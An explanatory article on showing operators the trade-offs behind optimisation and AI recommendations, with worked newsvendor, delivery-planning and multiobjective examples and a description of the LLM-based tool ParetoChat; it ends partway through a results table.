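# Showing the trade-offs behind AI recommendations in operational decisions

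## What is missing when an AI system gives a planner a single recommendation?

A decision support system is software that recommends an action to an operator, the person who makes the final decision. The operator might be a stock planner, a dispatcher or a nurse manager. These systems help people set order quantities in shops, fill operating theatres in hospitals, plan delivery routes, and choose which power stations run.

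The operator often receives a very short recommendation, such as "order 400 units", "take Route B" or "move the hip replacement to Thursday". It is based on a forecast, a list of limits, some statement of what the organisation wants, and a long calculation. Operations research, the branch of mathematics that builds these calculations, has traditionally judged them by their speed and how close they come to the best possible answer. More recently, researchers have asked what else the operator needs. In *Interpretable Optimization*, Lumbreras and Ciller argue that decision-makers need to understand the trade-offs, the constraints and the alternatives as well as the optimal solution.

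### How data become a recommendation

Many systems first use a statistical or machine-learning model to forecast something, such as next week's demand, from past data. They then use a second model to find the best action. This model contains decision variables (the quantities somebody can choose), constraints (the conditions any acceptable plan must meet) and at least one objective (a quantity to maximize or minimize). A solver, a program that searches the permitted plans, returns the best one it finds. In some systems, a learned model replaces the solver and maps the situation directly to an action.

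Serra (2025), in *What is the Best Way to Do Something?*, introduces these parts with a shopping problem. An apple costs $0.49 and contains 214 mg of potassium. An orange costs $0.50 and contains 232 mg. The shopper needs at least 235 mg and wants to spend as little as possible. With *a* apples and *o* oranges, the model is:

minimise 0.49*a* + 0.50*o*, subject to 214*a* + 232*o* ≥ 235, with *a* and *o* whole numbers of zero or more.

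The answer is two apples, for $0.98. If the shop sells slices, so that *a* and *o* can be fractions, the answer becomes about 1.013 oranges, for roughly $0.51. Changing that one assumption switches the recommendation from apples to oranges, even though the prices and the need for potassium stay the same. A shopper who hears only "two apples" would not learn this, or that an apple and an orange together cost just one cent more.

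Most real problems have several objectives. Suppose this shopper also values potassium beyond the minimum. Money and milligrams have no common unit, so the solver needs a weight, which sets how much one objective counts against another. Neither the price list nor the nutrition table contains that weight, but the best choice depends on it. Two oranges cost two cents more than two apples and supply 36 mg more potassium. Two apples remain the best choice if an extra milligram is worth less than about 0.06 cents to the shopper. Slightly above that value, two oranges are best.

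In practice, the model takes far longer to write down. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who build optimisation models in fields such as logistics, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. Clients arrived with vague or contradictory wishes, which the developers turned into equations over many meetings. When the developers lacked the probabilities needed to model uncertainty, they made simplifying assumptions or asked experts. They also accepted plans that were good enough within an agreed computing time, so the "optimal" plan may be the best one found in fifteen minutes. One transport analyst said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. That figure is one person's impression, and six of the 15 interviewees were doctoral students, but several interviewees said that missing requirements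 came to light only when someone looked at a proposed plan and objected. Developers often recorded assumptions and trade-offs in ad hoc notes or one-off presentations, so a later operator may have no record to consult.

### Prediction and recommendation

A prediction is about what may happen, and a recommendation is about what to do. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formalizes this distinction. A decision-maker must choose an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. A signal *s*, such as a fraud score, yields probabilities for the possible states, F(θ | *s*). Each action has a payoff in each state, *u*(*x*, θ), and the best action has the highest average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. Prediction supplies F but not *u*, and the paper calls the work of finding *u* "judgment".

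Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100 purchase has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and the bank would bear the whole loss. Approving then costs $5 on average. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank $10 in lost business, refusing costs $9.50 on average, and the bank should approve. If the bank puts that cost at $2, refusing costs only $1.90 on average, and it should refuse. The same fraud prediction therefore supports opposite recommendations, depending on the cost of turning away an honest customer.

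Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could supply the payoffs. That was reasonable in 2019 and is less so now, because a system can infer payoffs from past decisions or propose them itself. But an inferred payoff is still a claim about what the organisation values, and somebody has to accept or reject it.

Predictions also involve some value judgements. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out that whoever trains a predictive model must choose which measure of error to minimise, and sometimes picks one because it is easy to compute. Squared error, for instance, treats a forecast that is ten units too high the same as one that is ten units too low. Still, a forecaster can state a probability without ranking the outcomes, and later events can show that the forecast was poor. Recommending an order quantity requires deciding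 how bad an empty shelf is compared with unsold stock, and sales records alone cannot prove that judgement right.

*From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) developed methods that use data to prescribe decisions rather than only to forecast quantities. Many companies still forecast first and optimise second because, according to *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026), that is simpler and cheaper. This makes forecast accuracy a poor guide to how easily a recommendation could change. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) notes that a large change in a prediction may leave the best decision unchanged, while a small one near a boundary may change it. In the fruit shopper's case, the price of oranges could double and the answer would still be two apples, but if apples went up by two cents, the answer would be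 two oranges.

### Assumptions, balance and risk

An operator who sees only the recommended plan does not see the assumptions behind it, how it balances objectives, or the risk it carries.

Laufer and colleagues give a delivery company as an example of a hidden assumption. Its model calculates fuel use from distance at a fixed number of miles per gallon, so the company doesn't have to measure how consumption varies with speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. A dispatcher who sends a truck across town at rush hour may know that the assumption is wrong there, but nothing in the route on the screen shows that it matters.

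To illustrate the balance between objectives, they compare two ways of running a city's transport. Private firms might maximise profit, subject to a contract that guarantees a certain level of service to low-income neighbourhoods. A public agency might maximise access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, yet they can produce very different services. The reason is technical as much as political. Exceeding a constraint does not in itself improve a plan's score, so the profit-maximising plan tends to provide only the contractual minimum. A planner cannot tell from a finished timetable which goal the solver maximised and which it treated as a constraint.

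When a system replaces a range of outcomes with one number, the planner can't see the risk. Suppose Route A takes 40 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, while Route B always takes 47. Route A averages 46 minutes, so a system that minimises average time will recommend it. But a dispatcher who has promised delivery within the hour would want Route B. This is why *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) lists the probability of lateness among the things dispatchers need to know.

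In theory, a bare recommendation can also change how people choose. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the recommendation as a reference point, with losses relative to it weighing more heavily than equal gains. The model predicts overreliance, which means people follow the recommendation even when their own information should have led to a different decision. Their decisions therefore reveal less of what they privately know. In the delivery example, the dispatcher would not use their knowledge of rush-hour traffic.

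### Access to the model and an explanation of the plan

Aydın and colleagues argue that giving the operator the whole model would often fail as a remedy, and they distinguish interpretability from explainability to show why. A model, algorithm or solution is interpretable if a person can follow the reasoning directly from the way it works, as with a rule that sends each driver to the nearest unserved customer. Explainability refers to the additional means that help people understand and question a result when the process behind it is too complex to follow. A route that emerges from thousands of solver steps is not interpretable, but a dispatcher can still use the explanation that Route A has roadworks today. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) draws much the same distinction, treating explainability as the justification of a specific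 solution. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) instead uses "interpretability" to mean how well people can understand and work with a machine-made solution, which depends on the reader as well as on the model.

Access to the mathematics guarantees neither property. Goerigk and Hartisch, in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022), consider workers who want to know when they will have to work overtime or weekends. The full model might not help them, because even a linear model is hard to read for people who do not build models, and how it produces a solution is even harder to follow. Standard diagnostic tools have a similar limit. A shadow price, for example, is how much the objective would improve with one more unit of a scarce resource. It helps an analyst decide whether to hire another anaesthetist, but it is little help to a nurse who wants to know why she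 has the Sunday shift.

Britain's electricity market is one place where people want individual decisions explained. The company that balances the grid accepts bids from many power sources, now including some below one megawatt. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) reports that the company is under more pressure to be transparent because of a debate over "skip rates", roughly how often the control room passes over a cheaper bid for a more expensive one. A battery owner may know the market rules but not why a particular bid was rejected.

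Aydın and colleagues call this gap an "explanatory deficit": the distance between what a model can compute and what people need in order to trust, contest and act on its recommendations. The need differs with a person's position, and they distinguish four roles. In the scheduling of operating theatres, the roles and their questions look like this:

| Role | Who holds it | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
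| Model owner | The designer, or the hospital that runs the system | Which resource is the bottleneck, and does the model capture our rules? |
| Operator | The scheduler or clinical lead | How likely is an overrun, and what changes if I add staff? |
| Affected party | A patient or a member of staff | Why did my operation move, and what would bring it forward? |
| Oversight body | A regulator or auditor | Did the schedule respect clinical priority and treat patient groups fairly? |

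A bottleneck report that satisfies the model owner explains nothing to the patient. The operator's needs also vary, from a quick summary on an ordinary day to details of individual constraints when something has gone badly wrong. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) had already proposed a similar way of sorting explanations by role for machine learning. It also pointed out a constraint on all four roles, which is that the people who create and own a system decide how much of it to reveal and may withhold details to protect their intellectual property.

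*Explainable Optimization* is a call to action and reports no experiment of its own. It attributes several harms to missing explanations, such as dispatchers overriding good routes because they lack confidence in them. Much of this harm is plausible but has not been measured. The paper does cite evidence from trucking that associates opaque management software with a sense of injustice among drivers, and that sense of injustice with an intention to quit, but this evidence does not establish causation.

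Gurobi, which sells solvers, is more optimistic. It argues that optimisation already produces decisions an organisation can defend, because the firm can state the exact order of priorities behind a financial trade to a client, a compliance officer and an internal auditor. The argument has some merit, since an optimisation model has explicit objectives and constraints, which a large neural network generally lacks. But a list of priorities is more useful to the auditor than to the client who wants to know how much money is at risk, and it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody put into the model.

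### The claims on each side

The case for showing operators more rests on four claims, each of which needs a different test. The first is that people decide better when they can see the alternatives and their trade-offs, which an experiment can check by comparing outcomes. The second is that operators will override the system's recommendation more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right. A total count of overrides cannot test this because it does not separate the two cases. The third is that disclosure improves accountability, since an auditor can challenge a weight only if somebody has disclosed it. The fourth is that operators who see the reasoning will keep the skill they need when the system fails.

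A counterargument is that explanations slow people down and encourage bad overrides. *Unpacking Interpretability* cites earlier research in which people took longer to check more complex explanations. It also describes people's tendency to prefer solutions they can simulate in their heads, even when an opaque alternative is better.

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment at a fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022). *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. The employees in the experiment decide how many products to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted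 average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from an opaque machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. When employees perceived high uncertainty, they accepted the opaque model's advice more often and performed better with it, although the two models were similarly good. When they overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often and revenue fell. From interviews, the researchers concluded that employees had made up stories about how the simple model reached its numbers and trusted those stories too much, a habit the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting".

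This is a serious warning, but the two models differed in more than clarity. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers partly attribute its acceptance to this. The experiment also tested showing employees a formula rather than a trade-off. A moving average of sales doesn't include the cost of an unsold handbag or an empty shelf, so an employee could understand it completely without learning how to weigh one against the other.

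## How does one order quantity weigh overage against shortage?

The newsvendor model weighs the two costs missing from that moving average, those of an unsold handbag and an empty shelf. It is named after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller cannot reorder and loses money on unsold papers. Overage is the stock left over when the order is too large, and shortage is the demand left unmet when it is too small. Fashion shops, computer makers and restaurants planning a one-off promotion face the same problem.

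In this invented example, a clinic places a weekly order for a supply that expires at the end of the week. Demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Each unit left over costs the clinic $2, and each unit short costs it $8. These figures are enough to show everything that goes into a recommendation such as "order 117 units".

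### Ordering one more unit

Suppose the clinic plans to order 100 units and is considering one more. It will need the 101st unit only if demand exceeds 100, which happens half the time, so ordering it saves an expected shortage cost of 0.5 × $8 = $4. In the other half of weeks the unit goes to waste, which adds an expected overage cost of 0.5 × $2 = $1. The clinic should order the extra unit because the expected saving is larger than the expected added cost.

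Each additional unit is worth less because demand is less likely to reach it. Demand exceeds 116 in 21% of weeks, so the 117th unit reduces the expected cost of shortage by $1.69 and raises the expected cost of overage by $1.58. The 118th would save $1.58 and add $1.60, so the clinic should order 117.

To write this as a general rule, let *q* be the order quantity and *F*(*q*) the probability that demand is no greater than *q*. Let *c*ₒ be the cost of one unit of overage and *c*ᵤ the cost of one unit of shortage (the "u" stands for "underage", another word for shortage). One more unit is worth ordering as long as

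*c*ᵤ(1 − *F*(*q*)) > *c*ₒ*F*(*q*).

The left side is the expected shortage cost that the unit saves, and the right side is the expected overage cost that it adds. As *q* rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. At the best order they are equal, which rearranges to

*F*(*q*) = *c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. For the clinic it is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8, so the best order covers all demand in 80% of weeks. On a normal curve, the 80% point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at 116.8 units. When an order must be a whole number, *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the best order as the smallest quantity for which *F*(*q*) reaches the critical ratio. Here that quantity is 117.

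Burnetas derives the same formula with calculus in *Single Period Procurement Under Uncertainty*. The slope of the expected cost is *c*ₒ*F*(*q*) − *c*ᵤ(1 − *F*(*q*)), which never decreases as *q* rises, so the expected cost is lowest where the slope is zero.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the order. If the clinic's costs were $20 and $80, it should still order 117. If they were equal, it should order the median, the quantity that demand exceeds half the time. When overage is the more expensive mistake, the best order can fall below the median. In a teaching example from Georgia Tech, a newspaper costs the vendor 70 cents, sells for $1 and fetches 20 cents if unsold. A missed sale therefore costs the vendor 30 cents and an unsold copy 50 cents, so the critical ratio is 0.375. The vendor should buy 37 copies, even though there is an even chance that demand will be higher.

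In a shop, the overage cost is the purchase price minus what the leftover item sells for, and the shortage cost starts with the lost profit. Burnetas adds an amount for lost goodwill if disappointed customers may not come back. That amount doesn't appear on any invoice, and in healthcare the unrecorded part can be the largest. *Demand forecasting for platelet usage* describes this problem for platelets, a blood product with a short shelf life. Wasted units are expensive, but a shortage means costly same-day deliveries and can put patients' lives at risk, so hospitals hold more than they need. In the clinic's case, somebody had to combine all such considerations into one figure, $8.

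### Comparing three orders

For normally distributed demand, Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives a formula for the expected cost of any order:

*C*(*q*) = (*c*ₒ + *c*ᵤ)σ[*z*Φ(*z*) + φ(*z*)] − *c*ᵤ(*q* − μ), where *z* = (*q* − μ)/σ.

Here μ is mean demand, σ is its standard deviation, and *z* is the distance of the order from the mean in standard deviations. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. For the clinic, the formula and its two components give these weekly figures:

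| Order | Risk of running out | Expected leftover (units) | Expected shortage (units) | Overage cost | Shortage cost | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 | $16 | $64 | $80 |
| 117 | 20% | 19.2 | 2.2 | $38 | $18 | $56 |
| 133 | 5% | 33.4 | 0.4 | $67 | $3 | $70 |

Ordering the average costs the most of the three, even though it looks neutral. An order of 133 almost eliminates shortages but leaves a quarter of the stock to be thrown away in a typical week.

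The 20% risk means that the clinic runs out in one week out of five, not that a fifth of patients go without. In the weeks when it runs out, it is short by about 11 units on average, and over the long run it fails to meet only about 2% of demand. A nurse manager may think the recommendation reckless if shown only the 20% figure, or may not realise how often stock will run out if shown only the 2%.

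The cost curve is also flat near its lowest point. Ordering 110 or 125 costs about $60, only $4 more than ordering 117, but the risk of running out is 31% at 110 and 11% at 125. The $4 saving is a weak reason to prefer the solver's 117, so a manager who especially dislikes running out could order 125 instead.

### The price implied by an order

The rule also works backwards. If somebody recommends a quantity, and the demand forecast and overage cost are known, the shortage cost that would make that quantity the best one is

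*c*ᵤ = *c*ₒ*F*(*q*) / (1 − *F*(*q*)).

An order of 133 covers demand in about 95% of weeks, so it is best only if each unit short costs about $38 (2 × 0.95 / 0.05), nearly five times the clinic's own figure. The implied cost rises to about $86 for an order of 140 and over $300 for an order of 150.

Few operators could say offhand whether 133 is the right order quantity, but many more could say whether the clinic would pay $38 to avoid being one unit short, since they know what a courier charges and what happens to a patient who has to wait. The calculation is just as useful when nobody has stated a shortage cost. For instance, if a manager sets a safety rule that the risk of running out must stay below 5%, this amounts to implicitly valuing a missing unit at $38 or more for this clinic.

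Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, applied this reasoning to a hospital that had reserved operating-room time for 258 heart operations. When an operation finished early, the room stood idle, and when it ran over, staff worked late. The hospital reserved 338 minutes on average, while the operations took 367. The researchers estimated how long each operation was likely to take, given the patient and the procedure, then calculated the relative costs of idle time and overrun that would make the hospital's reservations optimal. By this estimate, the hospital treated an idle minute as about 60% more costly than a minute of overrun.

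That was surprising, because an earlier study of labour costs at two university hospitals had found that overruns were 75% more expensive than idle time. Olivares and colleagues offered another possible explanation: the forecasts behind the bookings were too short. If they were 20% too short, as other research suggested, the result reversed and an overrun minute counted about twice as much as an idle one. Some of the data fit this explanation. Operations involving several procedures overran 75% of the time, against about 60% for the rest, as if schedulers had not allowed enough for complexity. Surgeons also had a motive to understate how long an operation would take, because a shorter booking was easier to fit into the timetable. They had less need to do this for emergencies, which overran less often than other cases.

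The bookings alone could not show which explanation was right, and the clinic's order is ambiguous in the same way. An order of 133 is best if a missing unit costs $38 and the standard deviation is 20, but also if a missing unit costs $8 and the standard deviation is about 39. An operator can therefore dispute the implied cost of a missing unit only if the system also shows its forecast.

### When the demand assumption is wrong

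Suppose the clinic orders 117 units but the true standard deviation is 30. It will then run out in about 29% of weeks instead of 20%, and its expected cost will be $87 instead of $56. Most of the extra cost comes from the more variable demand itself, since even the best order for that demand, about 125 units, would have an expected cost of $84. In this case, underestimating the standard deviation matters more for the stated risk than for the choice of quantity, because a manager who prepared to run out in one week in five will run out in nearly three in ten.

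*Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) explains that the assumed mean and variance may be wrong because there is too little past data to estimate them well or because demand has changed since the data were collected. An established safeguard, proposed by Herbert Scarf in 1958, does not assume that demand follows a bell curve. It chooses the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all demand patterns with a given mean and variance. For the clinic this gives 115 units, with an expected cost of at most $80 whatever the shape of demand. The shape therefore matters little to the quantity here. But Scarf's method does not protect against a wrong mean or variance, because it takes both as given.

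Past sales can also consistently understate demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies a seller whose records show either demand or the stock on hand, whichever is smaller, along with a flag for the days when stock ran out. Without the flag, a sold-out day looks like a day of moderate demand. Suppose the clinic has always stocked 100 units and records only what it hands out. Its records will average 92 units, with a standard deviation of about 12. A system that treats these records as demand will recommend 102 units and report a 20% risk of running out, when the real risk is 46%. The arithmetic is correct, so only someone who remembers turning patients away would know that the recommendation is wrong.

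### The pull towards average demand

People who choose the quantity themselves make a different mistake, which is to order too close to average demand. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked business students to order imaginary "wodgets" over 30 rounds. Each sold for 12 francs and was worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 in the half of the rounds where a wodget cost 3 francs, and 75 in the half where it cost 9 francs. The students ordered about 177 and 134 on average, only about a third and a fifth of the way from the mean demand of 150 to the best order. The expected profit from these average orders was 5% below the maximum for the cheap wodgets and 61% below it for the expensive ones.

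A simple dislike of risk would lower both orders, and a simple dislike of running out would raise both, so neither explains this pattern. Schweitzer and Cachon also tested whether people were reacting to possible losses by raising demand so far that every order made a profit, but the pattern remained. The two remaining explanations are that people may start from average demand and adjust too little, or that they may want to avoid the regret of seeing that their order was far from actual demand.

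Before each decision, the students could look up the chance of running out and the range of profits for any order they were considering. They also saw their results after every round, yet their average orders barely changed. The students in the second experiment had all taken a class on the newsvendor problem the year before but still made the same mistake.

Later research has confirmed the basic finding. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, describe repeats of the first experiment at two universities, with 40 students at each. Average orders were 196 and 131 at one and 178 and 135 at the other. The repeats were part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, which retested ten prominent papers. Davis and Flicker also cite earlier work that found the same bias in professional purchasing managers.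 Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, found the bias consistently across 24 papers, but whether it was worse for high-margin or low-margin products depended on how the experimenters had set up the task. In *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors* (2022), people showed an equivalent bias in a pricing game with the same underlying mathematics. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found the bias in GPT-4 and two other older language models.

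These findings are mostly about averages. Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014), in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, objected that the only evidence for the effect had been group averages, which can hide large differences between people. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, the bias shrank substantially or disappeared when people received new results almost continuously. The improvement came from seeing many results from the same order, rather than from trying many different orders. According to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, participants saw hundreds of outcomes in a short time, whereas a clinic that orders once a week would need almost six years to see 300.

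As one remedy, Schweitzer and Cachon suggested letting managers forecast demand and having a computer convert the forecast into an order. Many decision support systems now work this way. Schweitzer and Cachon expected that some managers would resent losing control and others would adjust their forecasts to get the order they wanted. The arrangement also moves the weighing of shortage against overage into software, where the operator may never see it.

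This makes overrides hard to judge. Suppose the system recommends 117 units and the nurse manager orders 106. She may have been drawn towards average demand, or she may know that a new clinic nearby has taken some of her patients. Working backwards from her order helps to distinguish these explanations. An order of 106 is best if a missing unit costs only about $3.20, or if it still costs $8 but average demand has fallen to about 89. If she believes neither, she has good reason to reconsider.

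### The figures behind one recommendation

The nurse manager would need the following figures to judge the order of 117, whatever form the display takes. She may have more information than the system about the first two, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Figure | Value for an order of 117 |
|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Mean 100, standard deviation 20, with a note on whether past records include unmet demand |
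| Unit costs | $2 for each unit left over, $8 for each unit short |
| Risk of running out | 20% of weeks, by about 11 units on average when it happens |
| Expected leftover and shortage | 19 units and 2.2 units a week |
| Expected cost | $56 a week |
| Nearby orders | 110 costs $60 with a 31% risk of running out; 125 costs $60 with an 11% risk |
| If a unit short cost $4 or $16 | Order about 109 or about 124 |
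| If the standard deviation were 30 | Order about 125; an order of 117 would run out in 29% of weeks |

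## How can a planner see the choice when there are several objectives?

The clinic's leftover stock and shortages both had a price in dollars. Many operational choices are more like the shopper's money and potassium, with no agreed price between the objectives. Suppose a delivery company has three plans for next week:

| Plan | Cost ($ thousand) | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12% |
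| B | 112 | 7% |
| C | 120 | 2% |

A planner could justify any of these plans, but not a plan D that costs $115,000 and delivers 8% late, because B is cheaper and has fewer late deliveries.

### Pareto efficiency

A plan is Pareto-efficient if it cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, give the formal version. Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ be the objectives, all to be made as small as possible. A permitted plan *x*\* is efficient if there is no other permitted plan *x* with

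*f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*x*\*) for every *i*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) < *f*ⱼ(*x*\*) for at least one *j*.

An option passes this test if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A, B and C pass, and D fails because of B. A planner can reject D without deciding how much lateness matters, but choosing among A, B and C requires that decision.

The test covers only the objectives in the model. Miettinen and colleagues warn that the real efficient set may remain unknown if some objectives are missing or only approximate. If B needs night shifts and D does not, a planner who cares about the drivers could reasonably prefer D, but software that counts only cost and lateness would discard D before the planner saw it.

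### Weights, limits and targets

Most solvers minimise a single number, so somebody has to turn the two objectives into one problem. The most common way is a weighted sum. If *w* is the price of one percentage point of lateness, in thousands of dollars, the solver minimises cost + *w* × lateness. The three plans then score as follows:

| Price of one point of lateness (*w*) | A | B | C | Recommendation |
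|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 119 | 122 | A |
| 1.9 | 122.8 | 125.3 | 123.8 | A |
| 2 | 124 | 126 | 124 | A or C |
| 2.1 | 125.2 | 126.7 | 124.2 | C |
| 3 | 136 | 133 | 126 | C |

The recommendation switches from A to C when *w* passes 2. No weight selects B, because B beats A only if *w* is above 2.4 and beats C only if *w* is below 1.6. On a graph of cost against lateness, the straight line from A to C passes through $110,000 at 7% late, and B costs $2,000 more than that. If B cost $109,000, any weight between 1.8 and 2.2 would select it. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for efficient outcomes that no weighted sum can select.

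Sometimes this does no harm. A company that can run A one week and C the next will average $110,000 and 7% late, which is better than B. But the company may have to commit to one plan, or a customer may not accept a week with 12% late. B is then a serious option, and a planner who moves a slider for *w* will never see it. The planner will see the cost jump by $20,000 as lateness falls from 12% to 2%, and may conclude there is nothing in between.

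The epsilon-constraint method avoids this by setting a limit on one objective and optimising the other. The cheapest plan with at most 8% late is B, and the same is true for any limit from 7% to just under 12%. Any limit from 2% to just under 7% gives C. Implementations often add a tiny reward for doing better on the limited objective, so that if two plans are equally cheap, the solver returns the one with the lower late rate. Like the clinic's 5% safety rule, a limit implies a trade-off. Tightening this one from 7% to 6% adds $8,000 to the cost, but the planner finds this out only by running the solver with both limits.

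A planner can also name a target for every objective, which together form a reference point. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, give a formula for finding a nearby efficient plan. Leaving out a small term that breaks ties, the solver minimises the largest shortfall:

max over *i* of μᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the target for objective *i* and μᵢ puts the objectives on a common scale. Suppose the targets are $108,000 and 6% late, and the scale divides each gap by the range across the efficient plans, which is $20,000 for cost and 10 points for lateness. A misses its lateness target by 0.6 of the range, and C misses its cost target by 0.6. B misses by 0.2 on cost and 0.1 on lateness, so the solver picks B.

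Targets are easier to state than weights because they are in the same units as the results. But scaling the objectives by their ranges still involves a judgement, because it treats $20,000 as equal to 10 points of lateness. A planner who sees only the targets would not know this.

Some systems instead rank the objectives in a strict order of priority, which is known as lexicographic optimisation. The solver optimises the top objective and uses the next one only to choose among plans that tie. This gives A if cost comes first and C if lateness comes first but, like the weighted sum, never gives B.

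### Exploring plans one at a time

With three plans, the best display is probably the table at the start of this section. Real problems can have thousands of efficient plans, and interactive methods let the planner look at a few of them and direct the search. In the usual process, as Miettinen and colleagues describe it, the software shows the best and worst values of each objective and then offers a first plan. The planner responds, the software produces one or more new plans, and this repeats until the planner is satisfied or tired. Planners often learn what is possible before settling on a region to search closely, and they may change their minds along the way.

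The methods differ mainly in what the planner has to supply:

- **STEM**, from 1971, starts with a compromise plan, and the planner names an objective that may get worse. A planner looking at B might let the cost rise to $120,000, and the next plan would be C.
- **NIMBUS** needs a decision about every objective. The planner marks each one as something to improve, improve up to a target, keep as it is, allow to worsen as far as a limit, or leave free. Starting from A, the planner could ask for lateness to improve to 8% and let the cost rise to at most $115,000, which leads to B.
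- **NAUTILUS** starts from a deliberately bad point and improves every objective at each step. The planner ranks the objectives, divides points among them or gives ratios to show where improvement matters most.

The reasons for using NAUTILUS are psychological. In *NAUTILUS method*, Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010) assumed that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, and so may stop searching when every new plan means giving something up. Miettinen and Ruiz add that people can become anchored to the first plan they see, and cite experiments in which people felt more conflicted about a decision when they had to make explicit trade-offs.

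In the delivery example, NAUTILUS would start from the worst cost and the worst lateness among the efficient plans, $120,000 and 12%. If the planner wants both to improve equally and chooses to take four steps, the first step leads to $118,000 and 10.75%. No actual plan has these values, but the final plan will be at least this good on both measures. Both numbers have improved, but A is now out of reach because its lateness is too high, and C because it is too expensive. The planner can see this trade-off only in the ranges that NAUTILUS displays alongside each step. The best reachable cost has risen from $100,000 to $112,000, and the best reachable lateness from 2% to 7%. A planner who dislikes this can go back a step.

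Other designs require less input from the user. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), a traveller names one objective to improve, and the software searches for an efficient route guaranteed to be better on that objective. The researchers designed this form of interaction with its intended users.

### Asking for plans in ordinary language

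Even these methods require a planner to learn a procedure. Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built ParetoChat so planners could type requests such as "this is too expensive, try something faster". A large language model (LLM) converts each request into weights, priorities, targets or limits, and an ordinary solver then finds the plan. The LLM cannot add constraints or change the solver, which keeps errors in interpreting a request separate from errors in calculating the plan.

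One LLM agent decides whether the message is a request, feedback or both, and another chooses the method and its settings. After the solver returns a plan, a third agent reports the objective values and explains how it interpreted the request. The planner can save the plan, reject it or refer back to it later. If the solver returns a plan the planner has already seen, the software changes the settings and tries again, up to three times.

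In one demonstration, the user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time and got a plan with an average delivery time of 36 minutes for €9,000. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes and got 34 minutes for €25,000, then asked for something in between and got 35 minutes for €14,000. This is a quick way to learn what faster delivery costs, but the second answer was misleading. ParetoChat replied that it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, although a plan with exactly 30 minutes was available for €100,000. Ceyhan attributes the choice to the user's earlier interest in balance. That may have been a sensible guess, but the user never learned that 30 minutes was possible or what it would cost.

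To compare ParetoChat with older methods, Ceyhan used a simulated decision-maker, which was also an LLM. A hidden formula scored every plan. The simulated decision-maker did not know the formula but could look up the score of any plan it had seen, so it had to discover its own preferences by exploring. It could make up to 15 requests. The test problems were knapsack problems, which involve choosing items under a weight limit, and set-partitioning problems, which resemble assigning every order to exactly one courier. Each method had 30 runs on each type of problem. When the hidden formula was a simple weighted sum, the results were:

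| Problem | Efficient outcomes (average) | Plans reviewed: ParetoChat / NIMBUS / reference point | Runs that found the best plan: ParetoChat / NIMBUS / reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 162 | 5.3 / 14.0 / 13.3 | 15 / 22 / 7 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 4,928 | 6.1 / 17.8 / 18.1 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 2,155 | 5.6 / 14.8 / 19.5 | 5 / 3 / 14 |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 62 | 5.6 / 10.5 / 9.5 | 20 / 17 / 19 |

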